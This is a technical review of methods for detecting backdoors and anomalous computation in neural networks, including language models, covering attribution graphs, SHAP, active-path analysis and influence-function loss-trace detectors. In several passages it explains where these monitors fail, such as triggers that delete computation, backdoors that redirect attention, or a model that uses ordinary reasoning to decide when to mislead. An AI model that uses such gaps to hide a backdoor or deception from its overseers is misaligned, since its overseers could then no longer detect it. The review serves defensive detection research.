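Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between several methods is a safe reason to accept an attribution when interventions would take a lot of compute. They took the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a middle layer of GPT-2 small and trained small classifiers to predict from them whether a film review is positive. They used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method to attribute each classifier's output to the features.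 Then they changed the features inside GPT-2 one at a time and measured the effect on the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful".

With a nonlinear classifier, the three methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. The rankings did not predict the direction of the effects (correlations of −0.16 to −0.03, none statistically significant). Agreement between methods was therefore a poor guide to whether any of them was right, perhaps because they all fail in the same ways.

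An important weakness of the experiment is that the attributions explain the small classifier, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own preference between two words. If the classifier relies on different features from GPT-2, even a perfect attribution would match the interventions poorly. The results also come from one layer of one small model on one task, so they are better evidence against trusting agreement than against SHAP in general.

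Xie and Al-Moubayed then tried edits with a known effect, adding a clause that expresses a sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting the one emotional word from a review. They tested how well the credits picked out the features whose activity had changed. SHAP's AUROC was 0.79 for additions but 0.52, close to chance, for deletions, even though GPT-2's output shifted in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. If this holds for other models, an alarm based on such credits might detect a trigger that adds something to the computation but miss cases where the model skips a step it normally takes.

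## Attribution graphs as fingerprints of reasoning errors

A list of attribution scores shows how much each component contributed to an output. An attribution graph also shows how the components affected one another, so it might distinguish two computations that use the same components in different ways. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) used such graphs to detect mistakes in a language model's arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.92. But its detector learned from labelled mistakes, which an anomaly detector doesn't have.

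### Building the graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, developed the version of the method that most later work builds on. A single neuron in an MLP layer often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. The paper therefore replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, which are much wider networks trained to give the same output as the MLP while using only a few of their units on any one input. Many of these units, called features, respond to a single recognisable concept.

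For each prompt, the method then works as follows:

1. Run the model and record which features are active.
2. Add an "error node" wherever the transcoder fails to reproduce the MLP's output exactly. With these corrections, the replacement gives the same output as the original model. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, it does so only on this input, because the corrections are specific to it.
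3. Hold the attention patterns fixed, along with the factors that normalise the residual stream. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's words, earlier features and error nodes.
4. Trace the contributions back from the output and remove the nodes that have little influence on it.

The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" promotes a feature for "the sum ends in 5". If the first feature has an activation of 2 and the connection has a strength of 1.5, the first feature contributes 3. If a word in the prompt contributes 0.5 and an error node contributes another 0.5, the total is 4, and the error node's eighth of it is unexplained.

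To measure influence over several steps, Ameisen and colleagues convert the absolute values of each node's inputs into shares, here 3/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If the "ends in 5" feature supplies 40% of the output's input, the first feature has an influence of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 through it. Where *A* is the matrix of all these shares, the total influence over paths of every length is

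*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*.

### From a graph to a verdict

Zhao and colleagues trained a transcoder for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active at a time. They asked the model to solve problems step by step, built one attribution graph per step, and kept the nodes and connections that accounted for about 80% of the influence on the output.

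The graphs vary in size, so they summarised each one with a fixed list of statistics. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learned to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct. The table shows how well it did on arithmetic when they removed one group of statistics at a time:

| Statistics removed | Examples | AUROC on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
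| None | | 0.925 |
| Shape of the graph | Density of connections; shortest path from the prompt to the output | 0.909 |
| Overall statistics | Number of nodes; the model's confidence in the next word | 0.896 |
| Node statistics | Strength of active features; influence of error nodes; active features per layer | 0.883 |

The shape of the graph mattered least, although the idea of a "structural fingerprint" might suggest the opposite.

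The experiment used three kinds of problem: logical expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For the first two, a larger language model judged each step and a program checked it independently. Zhao and colleagues kept only the steps on which the model and the program agreed. For GSM8K they relied on the larger model's judgement. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation that uses an earlier wrong number should count as correct.

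They compared the classifier with measures of the model's confidence, measures of how its activations change from layer to layer, and probes trained on the average activations during a step:

| | Logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC: graph classifier | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| AUROC: best other method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
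| AUROC: best probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| False alarms when catching 95% of errors: graph classifier | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| False alarms when catching 95% of errors: best other method | 88% | 63% | 86% |

The graph classifier did best on every task. On arithmetic, it also led when Zhao and colleagues looked separately at expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, so it wasn't just detecting longer expressions, which produce more mistakes. The logic score is less certain because the test set, one fifth of the steps, contains only about 50 errors.

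Even on arithmetic, the method would be hard to use as an alarm, because catching 114 of the roughly 120 errors in 10,000 steps means also flagging about 3,700 correct steps. It also takes orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives, and Zhao and colleagues present it as a scientific instrument rather than a practical monitor.

It is unclear how much of the advantage comes from attribution. The node statistics include the strength of feature activations, which can be measured without tracing any effects. A classifier that used only those activations would be a fairer baseline than the probes, which scored barely above chance, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

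### When the signal appears

At each word, a language model predicts the next one. Zhao and colleagues drew each graph at the last word of a step, so it explains the model's prediction of the first word after the step, when the mistake was already in the text. The computation that caused the mistake appears in the graph only to the extent that it affects this later prediction.

They also drew the graph at the last word of the previous step, before the mistake. The AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.860 on arithmetic and from 0.759 to 0.687 on logic, but stayed at 0.70 on GSM8K. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model writes the step, and might partly reflect conditions in which the model tends to go wrong.

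The later graph might also include the model's reaction to its own mistake. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) describes attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond differently to "18 + 5 = 23" and "18 + 6 = 23", with no clear sign that the model first works out the sum. If Llama has similar heads, a graph could show that an answer is wrong without showing what produced it.

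### Two corrected calculations

Zhao and colleagues used interventions to argue that the flagged features cause the errors. In one example, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of first adding 7 to 14. The classifier flagged this step, based mainly on statistics indicating an unusually strong feature in a late layer. The researchers traced this to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero and let the model continue from just before the mistake, it added 14 and 7 and reached the correct answer, 147.

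In the second example, −(5 + 4 × 9), the model treated the leading minus sign as a subtraction from −1 and answered −42. When the researchers strengthened a multiplication feature, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and got −41.

These experiments show that changing the two features can change the model's answer, but they are weaker evidence that the features caused the original errors. A last-layer feature for multiplication probably promotes words such as "multiply" directly, so suppressing it would make the model less likely to multiply, whatever caused the mistake. The researchers also knew the correct next step when they chose which feature to change and in which direction. To support the causal claim, one would want to know how often the same procedure corrects other flagged steps, how often it breaks correct ones, and whether changing unflagged features works as well. Zhao and colleagues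 call the study exploratory and describe the first correction as a proof of concept.

### Labelled errors and trusted data

On arithmetic, the classifier learned from roughly 1,500 labelled errors. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether a detector could work from only the graphs of correct steps, as Keenan and colleagues' detector works from only trusted examples.

One of their plots suggests that detection would then be difficult. When they reduced the GSM8K statistics to two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the wider cloud of correct ones. They interpret many errors as "near misses" that closely resemble valid reasoning. The classifier can learn where errors are common within the cloud, but a detector based on distance from the centre would miss many of them. The errors might still stand out in the dimensions the plot omits.

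Someone looking for an unknown anomaly might have labelled examples of other anomalies, so it also matters whether a classifier trained on one kind of error can detect another. These are the AUROCs:

| Training data | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
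| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| Best method without training | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

In five of the six transfers, the classifier did worse than a simple confidence measure that needs no training, and in two it did worse than chance. Training on all three tasks largely solved the problem, but that requires examples of every kind of error.

The labels also record only whether an answer is correct, not how the model computed it, so an arithmetic model that responds to a hidden trigger but happens to give the correct sum would be labeled correct. The experiment therefore shows that attribution graphs contain information about whether a step is right, but not that they would expose a backdoor or that anyone could find the signal with trusted data alone.

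### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that holding attention patterns fixed makes some of their graphs "essentially useless". They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show why the model attended to that option, which was the important part of the computation. If a backdoor made the model attend to option C whenever a trigger appeared, the graph would trace the answer to the letter C, much as it would for a question whose correct answer is C, and a detector could miss the difference.

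Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. In one example, the model refused a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A detector could flag graphs with a large share of error nodes, but it might then detect unusual inputs rather than unusual mechanisms, because transcoders are likely to fail on any text unlike their training data.

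By default, the graphs include only active features, although an inactive feature may be the one that matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, other features suppress "can't answer" features when the model recognises a name. A detector might detect that a feature present in trusted graphs is missing from a new one, but the graph wouldn't show what had suppressed it.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A detector that checks for familiar features could therefore raise false alarms on prompts that the model handles in essentially the same way as familiar ones. Zhao and colleagues' summary statistics avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the features mean, but two quite different computations could have similar statistics.

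A replacement model can match the original's output without computing it in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also changed activity in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

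### What later work has repaired

Four months after *Circuit Tracing*, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to explain attention. If one writes the activity at the query word and at the key word as sums of features, the attention score splits into one term per pair of features:

score = Σᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ,

plus terms for biases and errors. Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the activations of features at the two words, and *w*ᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. A "multiple-choice question" feature with an activation of 2 and a "correct answer" feature with an activation of 3 would add 3 to the score if *w* were 0.5.

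In the World War II example, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They supported this by weakening these features on the correct option and adding them to the others. But they couldn't fully explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs that came from other words.

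Some attribution graphs record which attention heads carry each connection. When a model was asked whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red, both graphs had strong connections from features on the word "banana", but different heads carried them. A detector that ignored the heads might treat the two computations as more alike than they are.

The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. With this change, effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, and the resulting attributions may apply only to the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored the other words.

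Error nodes have become less of a problem in some models. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's words rather than to error nodes. For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer, the type that Zhao and colleagues used. The score for the same prompt is 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to all later layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Both models are small, so the score may not carry over to larger ones.

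*ADAG* (2026) instead traces effects between the model's own MLP neurons. This avoids the errors that transcoders introduce, but a single neuron may have several meanings. Some newer applications still hold attention fixed, including *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), which builds graphs of how a model uses retrieved documents to answer a question.

### Active paths in an intrusion detector

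Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, looked for a backdoor in a small network without using labelled anomalies. The network classifies internet traffic records as benign or malicious, and has 121 input features and about 10,500 weights.

The network's hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and output 0 otherwise. On any given record, the active units form paths from the inputs to the output, and along these paths the network is linear. Each input feature therefore has a slope βⱼ, and its contribution is

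φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ.

For example, let the output be ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − 3). At (5, 1) only the first unit is active, so the contributions of x₁ and x₂ are 5 and −1. At (5, 4) the second unit is also active, and its slope for x₂ cancels the first unit's, which changes the contribution of x₂ to 0 and leaves that of x₁ at 5.

The researchers planted a trigger in 1% of the data and labelled all the affected traffic as benign. The trigger set TTL_max, the highest "time to live" value among a connection's packets, to 66. (A packet's time to live limits how many network devices it can pass through.) In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest value, TTL_min, to 61.

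They computed the contributions for all records that the network had classified as benign, grouped similar records into clusters, and compared each cluster with the largest one, which they assumed to be normal. Each experiment produced one large and one small cluster, and the trigger features differed most between them. To remove the backdoor, they then zeroed the weights connecting these features to the paths most common in the small cluster.

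| | One trigger feature | Two trigger features |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered records in the small cluster | 3,233 of 3,236 | 3,143 of 3,573 |
| Clean records in the small cluster | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious traffic caught with the trigger, before removal | 5% | 0% |
| Malicious traffic caught with the trigger, after removal | 91% | 90% |
| Malicious traffic caught without the trigger, after removal | 91% | 91% |

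Removing connections from the identified trigger features restored detection of triggered traffic almost to the level for clean traffic, which is clear evidence that the backdoor depended on those features. Høyheim and colleagues measured this across the test data, so it is stronger causal evidence than two corrected calculations. It is weaker evidence about whether the particular paths mattered, because the removed connections came directly from the trigger features.

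The trigger was also easy to find without attribution. TTL_max is always between 62 and 64 in the clean data, so a check for unusual values would have picked out every record with a value of 66. Høyheim and colleagues didn't compare their method with any other, and they acknowledge that such experiments are still needed.

The method doesn't need a trusted set, but it does need a batch of data that contains the trigger, so it is a form of offline detection. It also can't distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or a strong correlation in the data, so an analyst has to decide, for example, whether a TTL value is a legitimate reason to call traffic benign.

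*FACADE*, an earlier proposal that Pai, Carranza and colleagues presented as a poster at a 2023 workshop, described a framework for "unsupervised mechanistic anomaly detection", intended mainly for adversarial attacks. It would estimate probability distributions over circuits and use them to study how circuits contribute to changes in the geometry of the network's activations. The abstract mentions promising applications but gives no detection scores. Such a detector would also have to allow for the possibility that several circuits can explain the same behaviour.

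## Attribution to trusted examples: how influence becomes an anomaly score

A detector can compare two computations by measuring whether they depend on the same weights, without identifying circuits, features or attention heads. Keenan and colleagues do this with influence functions, which statisticians developed to estimate how much each training example affects a fitted model. Their detector perturbs the weights and compares how the losses on new and trusted inputs change.

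The method detected backdoors well, including some that activation-based detectors mostly missed. The explanation of why it works is less certain, because it relies on an approximation that doesn't strictly hold for neural networks, and because influence functions have a mixed record at predicting the effect of changing the training data, which was their original purpose.

### The influence function

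Let *w*\* be the trained weights, which minimise the total loss *L*(*w*) = Σᵢ ℓᵢ(*w*) over the training examples. Let φ be anything that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a new input. The influence of training example *i* on φ is the rate at which φ would change if that example counted for slightly more in training:

IF(*i*, φ) = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

Here ∇ℓᵢ and ∇φ are gradients with respect to the weights. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss *L*, which describes how sharply *L* curves in each direction. More emphasis on example *i* pushes the weights in a direction that lowers ℓᵢ. They move far where *L* is nearly flat and very little where it curves sharply, so the formula contains the inverse of *H*. Multiplying by ∇φ gives the effect of this movement on φ.

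Take a model with a single weight *w* that estimates a typical value for the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(*w* − *z*)² on each number *z*. The total loss is lowest at *w*\* = 3, where its curvature is 3. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for the training example 6 and 3 − 4 = −1 for a new example, 4. The influence of 6 on the loss for 4 is therefore

−(−1) × (1/3) × (−3) = −1.

Giving more weight to 6 lowers the loss on 4, because it pulls the estimate up towards 4. The training example 1 has an influence of +2/3, because giving it more weight pulls the estimate away from 4.

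These are rates for tiny changes. If we remove the 6 altogether, the formula predicts that the loss on 4 will rise by 1. In fact *w* falls to 1.5 and the loss rises by about 2.6.

Neural networks add two difficulties. The first is the size of the Hessian, which has four trillion entries even for a small network with two million weights. The second is that the Hessian usually has no inverse, because some changes to the weights don't affect the loss. For example, doubling all the weights into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The loss is flat along that path, so inverting *H* would mean dividing by zero. The usual remedy, damping, replaces *H* with *H* + γ*I*, which adds a small curvature γ in every direction.

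### From an inverse matrix to a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by considering many settings of the weights instead of one. Each setting *w* has probability proportional to exp(−Σᵢ *c*ᵢℓᵢ(*w*)), so settings with a low loss are more likely. Here ℓᵢ(*w*) is the loss on example *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the emphasis on that example, normally 1. The Bayesian influence of example *i* is the rate at which the average of φ over all settings changes as *c*ᵢ increases.

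Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −ℓᵢ, and differentiating the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 subtracts the product of the averages. The result is

BIF(*i*, φ) = −(E[ℓᵢφ] − E[ℓᵢ] E[φ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

This needs only a sample of weight settings and the losses at each one. In the example with three numbers, *w* follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1/3, and the covariance of the losses on 6 and 4 is 1 + 1/18. The Bayesian influence is therefore about −1.06, while the classical formula gives −1. The extra 1/18 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the classical formula leaves out.

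If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the influence is negative, meaning that more training on one example would lower the loss on the other. Keenan and colleagues drop the minus sign, so in their method a high value means that the two losses tend to move together.

Sampling from all possible settings of a large network is infeasible, and the owner wants to know about one particular network anyway. Kreer and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights:

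*p*(*w*) ∝ exp(−β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²).

The number β controls how strongly the sampling favours a low loss, and γ controls how close it stays to *w*\*. Keenan and colleagues use γ = 10,000 for image classifiers. On its own, the penalty would let each weight vary with a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01.

To draw samples, both teams use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Each step is

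*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − (ε/2) [ *n*β · *g*ₜ + γ(*w*ₜ − *w*\*) ] + √ε · noise,

where *g*ₜ is the average gradient on a small random batch, *n* is the number of examples available for sampling, and ε is the step size. The gradient moves the weights towards a lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards *w*\*, and the noise keeps them moving.

### The algorithm

Keenan and colleagues compute influence with respect to trusted examples instead of training data, and use the model's prediction in place of the missing true label. If the model classifies an image of a frog with a checkerboard as "airplane", they use the loss on "airplane", because this shows which weights support the answer the model gave. For a language model, they use the average loss on the words it generated.

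The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set, so that the examples that guide the sampling aren't the ones used for comparison. For CIFAR-10, each set has 2,500 images. For language models, the sampling set has 4,096 prompts and the reference set has 313.
2. Run the original model on every reference and test input and keep its predictions as labels.
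3. Starting from *w*\*, take a series of sampling steps, with gradients from the sampling set only. Keenan and colleagues take 2,000 steps for image models and discard the first 250. For language models, they take 1,000 and keep them all.
4. At each step, record the loss on every reference and test input. This gives each input a "loss trace", a list of how its loss varied.
5. Calculate the correlation between each test input's trace and every reference input's trace.
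6. Combine a test input's correlations into one score, and raise an alarm if the score is too low.

The simplest way to combine the correlations is to average them. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues recommend averaging within each class and keeping the highest class average, because an image should behave like others of its class but not necessarily like those of other classes. Suppose a clean airplane image has an average correlation of 0.6 with trusted airplanes and 0 with each of the nine other classes, while a triggered frog image has averages of 0.2 and 0. If the classes are equally large, the overall averages are 0.06 and 0.02, which are easy to confuse. The highest class averages are 0.6 and 0.2.

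The offline version also compares test inputs with one another. It converts each correlation into a distance (1 minus the correlation), then uses UMAP to place the inputs on a map that keeps near neighbours close together. An input's anomaly score is its average distance on the map to the ten nearest trusted inputs.

### Why a backdoor should stand apart

If the sampled weights follow a normal distribution around *w*\*, the covariance of two losses is approximately

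Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ ∇ℓᵀ (β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹ ∇ℓ′,

which is the damped influence function without its minus sign. Here *H* is the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. We can choose perpendicular directions in the space of weights so that *H* assigns a single curvature λ to each. The covariance is then a sum over these directions. Each term is the product of the two gradients' components in that direction, times the multiplier

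σ = 1/(βλ + γ).

Directions with high curvature ("sharp" directions) get a small multiplier, because the sampler rarely moves far along them. Flat directions get a larger one.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because changing the weights in a sharp direction harms performance on normal inputs, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact must therefore depend on weights that trusted inputs barely use. The gradient on a triggered input should then lie mostly in flat directions, and the gradient on a clean input mostly in sharp ones. If the separation were complete, every product in the sum would be zero, and so would the covariance.

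In practice the gradients overlap. If a model has one direction with curvature 10 and another with curvature 0.1, and β = γ = 1, the multipliers are 1/11 and 1/1.1, so the flatter direction counts ten times as much.

| Input | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Variance of its loss | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (3, 0.5) | 1.05 | | |
| Clean | (2, 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
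| Anomalous | (0.5, 3) | 8.20 | 1.50 | 0.51 |

For the anomalous input, the covariance is (3 × 0.5)/11 + (0.5 × 3)/1.1 = 1.5. This is almost twice the value for the clean input, so a detector that used covariance would rate the anomaly as more normal than the clean input. The sampled weights vary most in the flat direction, and the anomaly's loss is very sensitive to changes in that direction, so even the small flat component of the trusted gradient produces a large covariance. Correlation corrects for this by dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses.

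The large variance is informative in itself, and correlation discards it. Keenan and colleagues therefore also test the concordance correlation coefficient,

CCC = 2 Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) / [Var(ℓ) + Var(ℓ′) + (μ − μ′)²],

where μ and μ′ are the average losses. It is high only if the two traces have a similar size and average as well as a similar pattern. If the averages in the example are equal, the clean input scores 0.94 and the anomalous one 0.32, a wider gap than correlation gives. Keenan and colleagues observed that backdoored inputs often have a higher average loss during sampling as well. They suggest that backdoor mechanisms may be more fragile than the features a network uses for natural images.

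### Problems with the geometric argument

The covariance formula assumes a regular model, in which the loss curves upwards in every direction from *w*\*. Neural networks are not regular, as the ReLU example showed. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the analysis as geometric intuition. The sampled correlations don't depend on the assumption, so the detector can work even if the explanation is wrong.

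The analysis also assumes that *w*\* minimises the loss on the trusted data. In the image experiments the trusted data came from the test set, which the networks had not trained on, so slightly different weights would probably fit those data better.

To check the geometry directly, Keenan and colleagues trained a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute its whole Hessian, to classify handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. They trained it on clean images first, then added a backdoor that makes it answer "0" when an image contains a faint noise pattern. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared length of the gradients on clean inputs, while reaching 90% on backdoored inputs took 1,605. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flatter directions.

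This supports the argument only in relative terms. The 1,605 directions are the sharpest 13%, so most of the backdoor's gradient still lies where the trusted loss curves more than usual. Adding the backdoor after the network had learned the normal task may also have contributed to the separation. If an attacker poisons the training data from the start, as in the checkerboard example, the network could learn the backdoor and the normal task together.

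Keenan and colleagues derive a condition for detection, *R*²*A* > 1. *R* is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and anomalous gradients. *A* is the variance of the anomalous loss divided by that of the clean loss. Both use the multipliers σ and assume all gradients have the same length. In the two-direction example, *R* is 0.76 because the anomaly overlaps more with the trusted input than the clean input does, but *A* is 6.4, so *R*²*A* is 3.7.

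For the small network, *R*²*A* was 1.15, slightly above the threshold. *R*²*A* is the square of the ratio of the clean correlation to the anomalous one, so 1.15 implies that the clean correlation is only about 7% higher, for example 0.80 against 0.75. If individual inputs varied by more than that, a detector would often confuse clean and anomalous inputs.

The true gap may be larger, because the calculation assumes that any two gradients have the same sign in every direction. In the small network, clean gradients tended to match the signs of trusted ones, especially in sharp directions, and backdoored gradients matched them less. If half the trusted inputs in the two-direction example have the gradient (3, 0.5) and half have (3, −0.5), the clean input's average correlation with them is 0.69, while the anomaly's is 0.05 because its positive and negative correlations nearly cancel. Matching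 signs could explain much of the detector's success.

The multipliers may also matter less than the argument implies. They differ noticeably between directions only if the curvature term is large compared with γ. With Keenan and colleagues' settings for image models (*n*β = 100, γ = 10,000), the multiplier in a given direction is halved when the average trusted loss has a curvature of 100 in that direction. With their settings for language models (*n*β = 10, γ = 50,000), the curvature must be 5,000. If few directions are that sharp, almost all the multipliers are equal, and the correlation is approximately the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

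Equal multipliers wouldn't necessarily harm detection. In the two-direction example, they give correlations of 1.00 for the clean input and 0.32 for the anomaly, a wider gap than before. But a cosine requires only one gradient per input and no sampling. Keenan and colleagues' baselines don't include this simpler score, so it is unclear how much the sampling contributes.

A more basic problem is that an anomaly can use many of the same weights as normal computation. The late "airplane" unit from the earlier example responds to both wings and the checkerboard. The loss on a triggered image therefore depends partly on weights that detect checkerboards, which trusted inputs don't use, and partly on all the weights that carry the unit's signal to the output, which both kinds of input share. If the triggered image's gradient were (2, 1), its correlation with the trusted input (3, 0.5) would be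 0.87. A detector would miss it if the correlations for clean inputs ranged from 0.8 to 1. The same could happen with a language model that uses its ordinary reasoning to decide when to mislead.

Conversely, an input can depend on flat directions without being anomalous. Those directions matter little for the trusted examples, so they also include the ones used by any legitimate ability the trusted set doesn't exercise.

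### How well influence predicts retraining

Researchers have long doubted whether influence functions can predict how retraining on different data would change a deep network. Basu, Pope and Feizi titled a 2021 paper *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile*. In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million. Its estimates were competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation. That is evidence that the approximation computes the influence formula well, but the formula might still predict the results of retraining badly.

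The direct test is to retrain the model. Kreer and colleagues trained an image classifier 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each subset, they predicted the loss on every test image by adding up the influences of the training images in the subset. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which is called the linear datamodelling score.

They compared the Bayesian method with three others. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, gradient similarity leaves the Hessian out and multiplies the two gradients, and TRAK compresses the gradients before comparing them. The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better when there were few training images to score and slightly worse when there were many. Both consistently beat gradient similarity and TRAK. This is some evidence that sampling captures information that plain gradients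 lack, at least for images.

However, the scores varied substantially when Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with different random seeds. For a given seed, the Bayesian method, EK-FAC and gradient similarity tended to score well or badly together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual training examples.

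The results on a language model were worse. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small model, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia passages:

| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| Bayesian influence function | 0.110 | 0.112 |

None of the methods predicted retraining well. The one that Keenan and colleagues build on did worst, scoring at best 0.110 after a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampling, because nobody yet knows how to choose β, γ and the step size for language models, and they expect better samplers to close the gap. Plain gradients did better in the only direct comparison on a language model so far.

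Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most of the settings tested. They give three reasons: approximating the inverse Hessian introduces unavoidable errors at this scale, fine-tuning may not reach a minimum of the loss, and changes in a model's parameters don't necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour. Methods that don't use the inverse Hessian avoid the first problem. The third matters less for Keenan and colleagues' detector, which measures how each loss responds, but a change in loss can still be too small to change what the model writes.

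Influence estimates may also reflect wording more than meaning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept Influence* that the training examples that standard methods rank as most influential on a language model often just share words with the test input. A keyword search can rival these methods at finding the source of a fact. In one case, a request about violent revenge mentioned legal and tax matters, and the influence estimates highlighted training data about law and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues propose measuring influence on a concept inside the model, such as a direction in its activations that represents "evil", instead of on one test output. This helps when one knows which behaviour to look for, but not when the anomaly is unknown, because one can't choose the concept in advance.

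Other evidence suggests that the estimates capture more than shared words. In Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found strong correlations between the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle", and between those on "3" and "three". Keenan and colleagues cite the 52-billion-parameter study as showing that influence reflects shared step-by-step reasoning on logic problems. Shared words and shared meaning or reasoning could both contribute to the total influence, and an alarm based on that total would not show which had changed.

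### Similarity instead of prediction

A detector only has to measure whether the model treats two inputs alike, not predict the effects of retraining. The correlation between loss traces directly measures how similarly the two inputs' losses respond to the same changes in the weights. Failures on retraining tests are therefore weaker evidence against the detector than they first appear.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) develop this use of influence. Their loss kernel is a table of covariances between the losses on every pair of inputs. They use it to map which inputs a model processes similarly, whether or not the model was trained on them.

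They prove that inputs with entirely separate mechanisms have a covariance of zero. Suppose a model's loss on additions depends only on weights *w*_A and its loss on divisions only on weights *w*_B. The total loss is then *L*_A(*w*_A) + *L*_B(*w*_B), and its exponential is a product of one factor for each group. The penalty for moving away from *w*\* splits in the same way. The two groups of weights therefore vary independently during sampling, and so do the losses.

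Two inputs can have a covariance of approximately zero even when they depend on the same weights. This happens, for example, when their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the multipliers are equal. Adam and colleagues also doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in completely separate weights.

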